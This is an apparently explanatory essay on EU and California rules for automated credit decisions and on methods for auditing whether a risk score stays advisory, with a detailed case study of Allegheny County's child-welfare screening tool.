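Suppose a software company sells lenders a tool that reads the documents an applicant uploads and lists any required ones that are missing, such as a payslip or proof of address. A clerk uses the list to ask the applicant for them. The tool prepares the file for a credit assessment but does not evaluate the applicant, so the company documents its reasoning, registers the tool and claims the exemption.

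At one lender, managers notice that applicants with three or more missing documents are more likely to default. They tell loan officers to treat this as a warning sign. A year later they program the lending system to refuse these applicants automatically.

The software hasn't changed since the lender bought it, but the lender now uses its output to evaluate creditworthiness. The exemption no longer covers this use, because the lender is profiling people when it infers from the missing documents how reliable they are. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. The lender therefore takes on the provider's duties, such as managing risks, writing technical documentation and assessing whether the system conforms to the Act. It may be unable to fulfil these duties for a tool it didn't build.

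The tool's purpose has clearly changed once refusals are automatic, but it is less clear whether it had already changed when the managers first described missing documents as a warning sign. The lender could argue that officers still decided for themselves, while an applicant could reply that the number was already materially influencing decisions. Designing the tool to delete its list once the file was complete would have been a better safeguard than a definition, because loan officers would never have seen the number.

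The software company may have to help the lender comply. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and companies that don't cooperate can be fined. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the obligation doesn't apply if the software company expressly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. The company can therefore avoid the obligation with one sentence in the manual, and without the documentation the lender may have to stop using the tool in this way.

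### Current dates and the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules don't apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but that July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The rules on classification, human oversight, changes of purpose and deployers' duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

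The amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change the definition of intended purpose, the Article 6(3) exemption, or Articles 14 and 26, so Article 26's separate requirement for trained overseers still applies.

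If a provider puts a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender's scoring model has no such deadline. This matters for the document checker, because a lender could argue that it had changed only how the system was used and had left the design alone.

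Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, and the AI amendment doesn't affect it. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so lenders could have relied on the contract exception much more easily.

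Member states seem to have resisted this. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, covers changes on pseudonymised data, scientific research, sensitive data in AI systems and breach notifications, but none to Article 22.

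Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Commission's wording could still return during those talks. Until the EU adopts a new text, the CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 in Schufa applies.

### California's test of human involvement

The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making define what the human has to do. Governor Newsom cited these regulations when he vetoed SB 7, and they took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, which include decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

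The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer to count as involved, they must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

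Suppose a loan officer understands the score, spends ten minutes on each file and may approve anyone, but refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers. In California she meets all three conditions, so the regulations don't apply. In Europe a court could well find that the lender draws strongly on the score, which would make the score an automated decision however carefully she reviewed each file. A clerk with no power to change the result would fail California's test, and this could be shown without calculating a refusal rate.

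California's approach is easier to check in advance, because a business can read its own job descriptions, training records and system permissions, but it is also easier to satisfy only on paper. The condition that reviewers analyse other information is the hardest to fake, but only if the business records what they opened and for how long.

California's rules are also milder. Europe prohibits the decision unless an exception applies, while California requires the business to give notice, explain how it used the technology and usually let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The regulations name lending, but California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies handle under federal financial and credit-reporting laws, so many loan refusals like OQ's will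 fall outside the regulations.

### Are the tests too vague or too costly?

A lender reading Schufa can't tell whether following the score in 80 per cent of cases counts as drawing strongly on it. The AI Act's terms "materially influencing" and "preparatory" are no more precise. Companies have to decide now how to build their systems, and may learn years later that a court disagrees. The uncertainty also hurts applicants. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for an interpretation, and her case then still had to go back to Wiesbaden.

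A fixed threshold for strong reliance would be clearer but easy to game. If the threshold were following the score in 90 per cent of decisions, a lender could get below it by approving a few more low scorers at random, without considering any applicant's circumstances. Published examples of what does and doesn't count as strong reliance would probably help more, and the AI Act requires the Commission to provide examples for its high-risk categories.

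Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council's changes to the data protection proposal would shorten the law but leave more of its meaning to guidance from regulators, whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. That may be a fair criticism for other parts of the GDPR, but in the Schufa case the regulator sided with the credit agency and the courts read the law broadly.

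EU lawmakers have partly accepted the objection about cost. In Regulation 2026/1744, they acknowledge that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the August 2026 date could have raised costs significantly. They also maintain that the changes don't reduce the level of protection. Most of the rules will give the same protection once they apply, but they won't yet protect an applicant assessed by a high-risk system in early 2027.

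California reduced compliance costs by narrowing the definition. An earlier draft of its regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That would have been close to the test in Schufa and would have covered the loan officer who refuses 98 out of 100 low scorers. The agency removed it after businesses objected that it would cover a great deal of ordinary software. The savings come largely from exempting businesses that let a qualified person make the final decision.

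## How to audit whether an output stays advisory: the Allegheny child-welfare score

The test in European law is how strongly a lender draws on a score, and the test in California is what the human reviewer does and has the power to do. Applying either test takes evidence from inside the organisation. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has given outside researchers an unusual amount of such evidence. Since August 2016, its Department of Human Services (DHS) has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate.

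### One score for one decision

State law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. For other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, staff can order an investigation or close the case, and the score is meant only for that choice. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives 15,768 reports for 2017, of which 11,751 left the choice to staff.

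The call screener enters the details of the call. The software then searches the county's records on everyone involved, which cover past contact with child welfare, jail bookings, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. It estimates the chance that a judge will remove a child from the home within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 per cent of the cases in the data used to test the tool, so a score of 20 means the estimated chance is in the top 5 per cent. According to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, fewer than half of the children who get the highest score are later removed.

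Screeners see only the highest score of any child in the household or, for some households, a label instead of a number. Allegheny County DHS (2024) explains that a report falls under a "high-risk protocol" if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, and under a "low-risk protocol" if the score is 12 or below and every child is aged seven or over. The software then preselects "investigate" or "don't investigate". Supervisors can override the selection and, the county says, regularly do. A preselected answer is still a little more than advice, because it takes effect unless someone changes it.

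The county also restricts the score to call screeners and their supervisors, so investigators, other caseworkers and the courts can't see it. This stated purpose is more precise than most because it specifies both the decision and the audience.

The description on the county's website is looser. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which in late October 2026 still described the tool as in use, says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm", not of removal. It also says staff use the score in deciding whether to provide services or other support. The wording may only be simplified for the public, but an auditor needs to know which decisions the score may inform, and the two descriptions differ on this.

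### When the software showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault made some database searches return zeros. Screeners therefore saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done on 11,802 reports (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

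Staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They also took the tool into account. After its launch, the share of reports investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent among those whose correct score put them in the highest-risk group, while the overall share stayed at about 45 per cent.

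Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. At that time the software marked the riskiest reports as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could close only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked this way and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake because of the fault, so they resisted the mistaken labels somewhat more often. Some of the wrongly marked families would have been investigated without the label, but the study can't show how many.

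Another reason for caution is that the researchers calculated the correct scores after some records had changed, such as who was suspected of the maltreatment. If an investigation changed the records, the new score could match the decision to investigate partly because that decision had led to the changes. The researchers think these changes mattered less than the fault itself.

They suggest that staff coped so well because screeners could still open the original records, which were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later wouldn't have that experience. In an early survey described in the county's FAQ, more than 60 per cent of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records again when a score was high. Some had already searched them, but others relied on the score because it had used the same data.

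### What staff discretion changed

In 2022 Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
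|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Following the tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

If staff had followed the tool alone, they would also have investigated more children in both groups, which accounts for part of the wider gap. But the ratio between the groups would have been larger too, at 1.36 instead of 1.16. Staff discretion therefore kept the tool from widening the gap. The figures for staff in the table barely changed after the launch, so the tool doesn't appear to have narrowed the gap much.

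One of the original findings no longer held after the correction. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0 per cent of children, and staff using it were right about 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the tool was right about 48.4 per cent and staff about 50.4 per cent, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The two datasets differed mainly in how children were identified and which reports were left out. Anyone auditing a tool should probably settle those choices before looking at the results.

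The county prefers later studies that found smaller racial gaps after the launch. In one, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county calls this study independent, although two of its three authors led the tool's development. Stanford researchers commissioned by the county estimated that the overall gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent.

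These studies compare periods before and after the launch, when other things changed as well. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), which summarises the Stanford work, reports that after the launch the county opened cases for 20 per cent fewer of the children it investigated at its discretion. The fall was similar, at 18.4 per cent, for abuse reports, where the tool plays no part, so the county concludes that other policies probably caused it.

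### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial avoids this problem. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one on a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in total, to two groups. When a team of about five social workers discussed a report, the software showed the children's scores only for households in one group. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

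Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores the teams could see. Seeing the scores didn't change the overall rate of investigation or the rate for children with high scores. The teams chose different children to investigate, apparently because the score summarised a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation, which the tool doesn't use. Racial gaps also seemed to narrow, but that result is tentative because only about 4 per cent of the children were Black.

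The main result isn't certain either. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, and the effect on it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Hospital records measure maltreatment only indirectly, but they have the advantage that the agency doesn't produce them. Removals are a poor test of a tool that predicts them, because the tool affects which families the agency investigates, and the agency usually has to investigate a family before a judge can remove a child.

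The trial gives auditors a reason not to treat all influence as a failure, because the score changed decisions, probably for the better, while the teams still made them. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found a similar pattern in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with it, they said that it gave too much weight to the past and left out the context.

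### Critics and the county's replies

The ACLU and researchers from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group audited a 2021 version of the tool. They object to using a single result for a whole household. In their example, someone reports concern about a five-year-old with a score of 5, but the family goes under the high-risk protocol because a 15-year-old sibling has a score of 18. When each household had a single label, 33 per cent of Black households counted as high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. The ACLU also objects to the use of jail and mental health records, and of facts about the past that a family can never change.

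The ACLU acknowledges that the county already assessed every child in a household before it had the tool. But the county could have shown a score for each child instead of a single number. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice before publishing and got no reply. The county says in its FAQ that the tool doesn't use race, but accepts that other factors in it are correlated with race.

The tool's use of data linked to disabilities is also disputed. The county told the Associated Press that it had used such data because they help predict a child's removal from home, and that it had sometimes dropped them when updating the tool (Fortune, 2023). Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, says every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of considers parents' mental health and substance use. The US Justice Department began investigating possible discrimination. It had published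 no findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools.

Another criticism is about whom the county consulted. The county points to six meetings about the project, including three open ones to which it invited more than 30 groups. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) objects that other people stood in for the families being scored, because the process evaluation lists only staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as stakeholders. Researchers later held discussion groups that included parents, and the response was mostly negative. The county replied that many of the concerns did not appear justified. It may be right about some of them, such as the fear that the tool increases racial gaps, but evidence about those gaps doesn't address a parent's objection to being scored at all.

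### Tracing decisions back to their evidence

The most direct audit starts with a random sample of adverse decisions. For each decision, the auditor lists the evidence, who found it, and whether that person had already seen the output. The auditor then crosses out the output and everything derived from it, and judges whether the remaining evidence would justify the decision. Washington State's hearing board faced a similar question late in the process, when a third of its AI-use cases turned out to have no support beyond a detector result.

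In Allegheny, if an auditor crossed out the score in a screener's written reasons, the caller's account would still count as separate evidence. It is less clear whether the family's history with the agency would, because the score is largely a summary of that history. A screener who writes "score of 19 and extensive history" may have listed the same evidence twice.

If an auditor traces 100 decisions and finds none that depended on the output alone, the true share could still be about 3 per cent (the rough 95 per cent upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size). Allegheny investigated about 41 per cent of reports under the first version of the tool, or roughly 4,800 investigations on 2017 numbers. If 3 per cent of those depended on the output alone, more than 140 investigations would be affected.

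Tracing also depends on files that staff wrote themselves. These files record the reasons staff gave, but a screener swayed by a score may sincerely cite something else. The other methods test for influence that staff don't report.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but published rates for Allegheny's "mandatory" label differ. An early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply 34 per cent, and Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) implies 39 per cent for December 2016 to November 2018. The studies cover different dates and leave out different cases. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time across all scores.

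Rates like these make it hard to claim that staff merely approve what the software recommends. A very low override rate is harder to interpret. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

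That would be the right rate if the software was wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If it was wrong in 1 in 5, the clerks missed nearly all the errors. The override rate alone cannot show whether they agreed with the software, lacked the time to check it, or found it safer not to argue.

A better measure compares how often reviewers override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones. Reviewers who exercise judgement should override the wrong ones much more often. In Allegheny, staff closed 43 per cent of the reports that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory. Staff were telling wrong marks from right ones to some extent, though the nine-point gap isn't large.

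The county documents and reviews overrides, and in 2024 it planned to give screeners feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken decisions. This could help if the feedback is based on what later happened to the children. Screeners could also learn from it that overriding attracts attention. Some had already told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

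### Looking for a jump at a threshold

Families who score 17 should be much like families who score 18, but in Allegheny only the latter can get the high-risk label. If the label has no effect, the rate of investigation should rise about as much from 17 to 18 as it does from 16 to 17. A much larger rise at 18 suggests that staff are responding to the label.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staff investigate 44 per cent of reports with a score of 16, 46 per cent at 17 and 62 per cent at 18. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate at 18 would be 48 per cent, so the jump is 14 points. A real audit would use the probabilities behind the scores, because a 20-point scale is too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep rise.

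The county's published rates for the first version are coarser still:

| Category shown by the tool | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Low | 31% |
| Medium | 42% |
| High | 47% |
| Mandatory | 61% |

The largest step, 14 points, comes where the "mandatory" label begins. The label may have caused some of it, but families in the top category also had higher predicted risk, and the table can't separate the two.

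The current rules allow a second comparison. A household with a score of 19 gets the high-risk label if its youngest child is 15, and a number if that child is 16. An auditor could compare households whose youngest child is just under or just over 16, though there may be too few of them to give a clear answer.

The method assumes that staff can't choose which side of the threshold a case falls on. Some Allegheny screeners reran the tool with slightly different information to understand how it worked. If others did this to get a score above or below the threshold, the families on each side would no longer be comparable. The audit trail should keep every run, and an unusual number of scores just to one side of the threshold would be a warning sign. As Grimon and Mills point out, such studies also measure an effect only at the threshold. Staff could follow the score closely from 1 to 20 without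 any jump in their decisions at that point.

### Showing the output and hiding it

The Colorado design gives a clearer answer, and an organisation can use it on a small scale. In an invented example, a lender's software flags some loan applications as risky. The lender picks 200 flagged applications and shows loan officers the flag on a random 100 of them. The officers refuse 55 of the applications with a visible flag and 30 of those with a hidden one.

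The difference is 25 percentage points. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two refusal rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the numbers of files, the 95 per cent confidence interval is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

This gives 0.25 ± 0.13, or about 12 to 38 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lender also can't explain the difference by saying that flagged applicants were weaker, because all 200 had flags and only the display differed. Seeing the flag caused an estimated 25 additional refusals for every 100 flagged files.

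The test doesn't show that the flag decides the outcome, because officers still approved 45 of the 100 applications on which they saw it and would probably have refused about 30 without it. The flag caused roughly 25 of the 55 refusals, but nobody can tell which ones, so the test can't prove that a particular applicant lost a loan because of the flag.

The additional refusals may have been correct. To find out, the lender could ask a panel to reassess all 200 files without seeing the flag or the decision. It should also test some unflagged files, because officers may read an application less carefully when the software has raised no concern. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many files.

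If the flag is hidden, all its effects must be hidden too. If the software puts flagged files at the top of the queue or sends them to a stricter officer, people can work out which files were flagged. The Colorado researchers kept each household in one group for a similar reason. If a family had switched groups after a second report, the teams might have remembered a score they were no longer supposed to see.

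### Planting errors and testing reviewers

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study wrong scores only because the software had failed by accident. They note that randomly showing staff false scores in real child-welfare cases would be unethical. An auditor can more safely insert errors into copies of closed cases, or into live cases if someone corrects each error before any decision takes effect.

The test needs plausible errors. A reviewer can easily spot squirrels in a Draft One police report, but can find a false prior arrest only by checking the record. The test also needs errors in both directions, since Allegheny's staff noticed scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. It needs correct outputs too, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

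Small tests can give false reassurance. A reviewer who catches all of 20 seeded errors could still have a miss rate of up to about 14 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Reviewers who know they are being tested will also read more carefully than usual, so the result is probably closer to their best performance than their normal one.

Laboratory experiments show how much an automated aid can reduce people's attention. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that mattered, compared with 59 per cent among students whose aid failed to announce those events. Both groups' instruments showed the same information.

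The Allegheny results are more encouraging than those from the simulator, but they come from professionals whose decisions affect families, not from students. The tasks also differ, because an instrument reading can be checked immediately, while a forecast about a child can't be checked until later. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on an aid, and having to answer for a decision makes them rely on it less.

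A language model's errors can mislead trained people in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave two groups of physicians in Pakistan written cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, and planted errors in some of one group's suggestions. That group diagnosed the cases less accurately than the other, although all the physicians had been trained to use AI.

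One remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when the software simply gave an explanation with each suggestion, but they liked the designs less. The Colorado teams partly followed this approach by having someone read out the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, though they didn't record a first decision.

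Recording it would help an auditor as well, because it shows how often people change their minds:

switch rate = initial disagreements that end in agreement with the output / all initial disagreements

Suppose two reviewers each handle 200 files and override the software's recommendation in 10 of them, an override rate of 5 per cent. The first reviewer initially disagreed with the software in only those 10 files and never changed her mind, so her switch rate is zero. The second initially disagreed in 40 files and gave way in 30, a switch rate of 75 per cent. He may have learned something from the output in those 30 files or given up on his own judgement, so those are the files for an auditor to read.

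This works only if reviewers make a real first judgement. If they know that advice is coming, they may click through the first screen, so the auditor should also check how long they spend on it.

### Checking who saw the output

An auditor can use access logs to check whether only approved people saw an output. The auditor compares each viewer's role with the list of approved roles, and the time of each viewing with the time of the decision. In Allegheny, an investigator who opened a score would break the access rule. A supervisor who opened one a month after the screening decision would have an approved role but might be using the score for something other than screening. Usage totals like Detroit's counts of face searches can't reveal either problem.

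One family's account suggests why such a check matters. The county took custody of Andrew and Lauren Hackney's seven-month-old daughter in 2021, after a hospital treated her for dehydration. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, told ABA Journal that when the parents asked how to get their daughter back, their caseworker answered, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk" (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*). The county maintains no caseworker ever sees the score.

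Nobody has proved that the conversation happened as Frank describes it. If it did, the caseworker might have opened the score, heard about it from a colleague, or assumed it was high. A log could show only whether the caseworker had opened the score.

Scores can also appear in other documents. The Colorado teams wrote the score in their discussion notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that an investigator who read the notes could have learned the score, though they heard of no case where this happened. The tool's log would not have recorded it, so an auditor should search case notes, emails and court filings for scores and for phrases such as "high-risk protocol".
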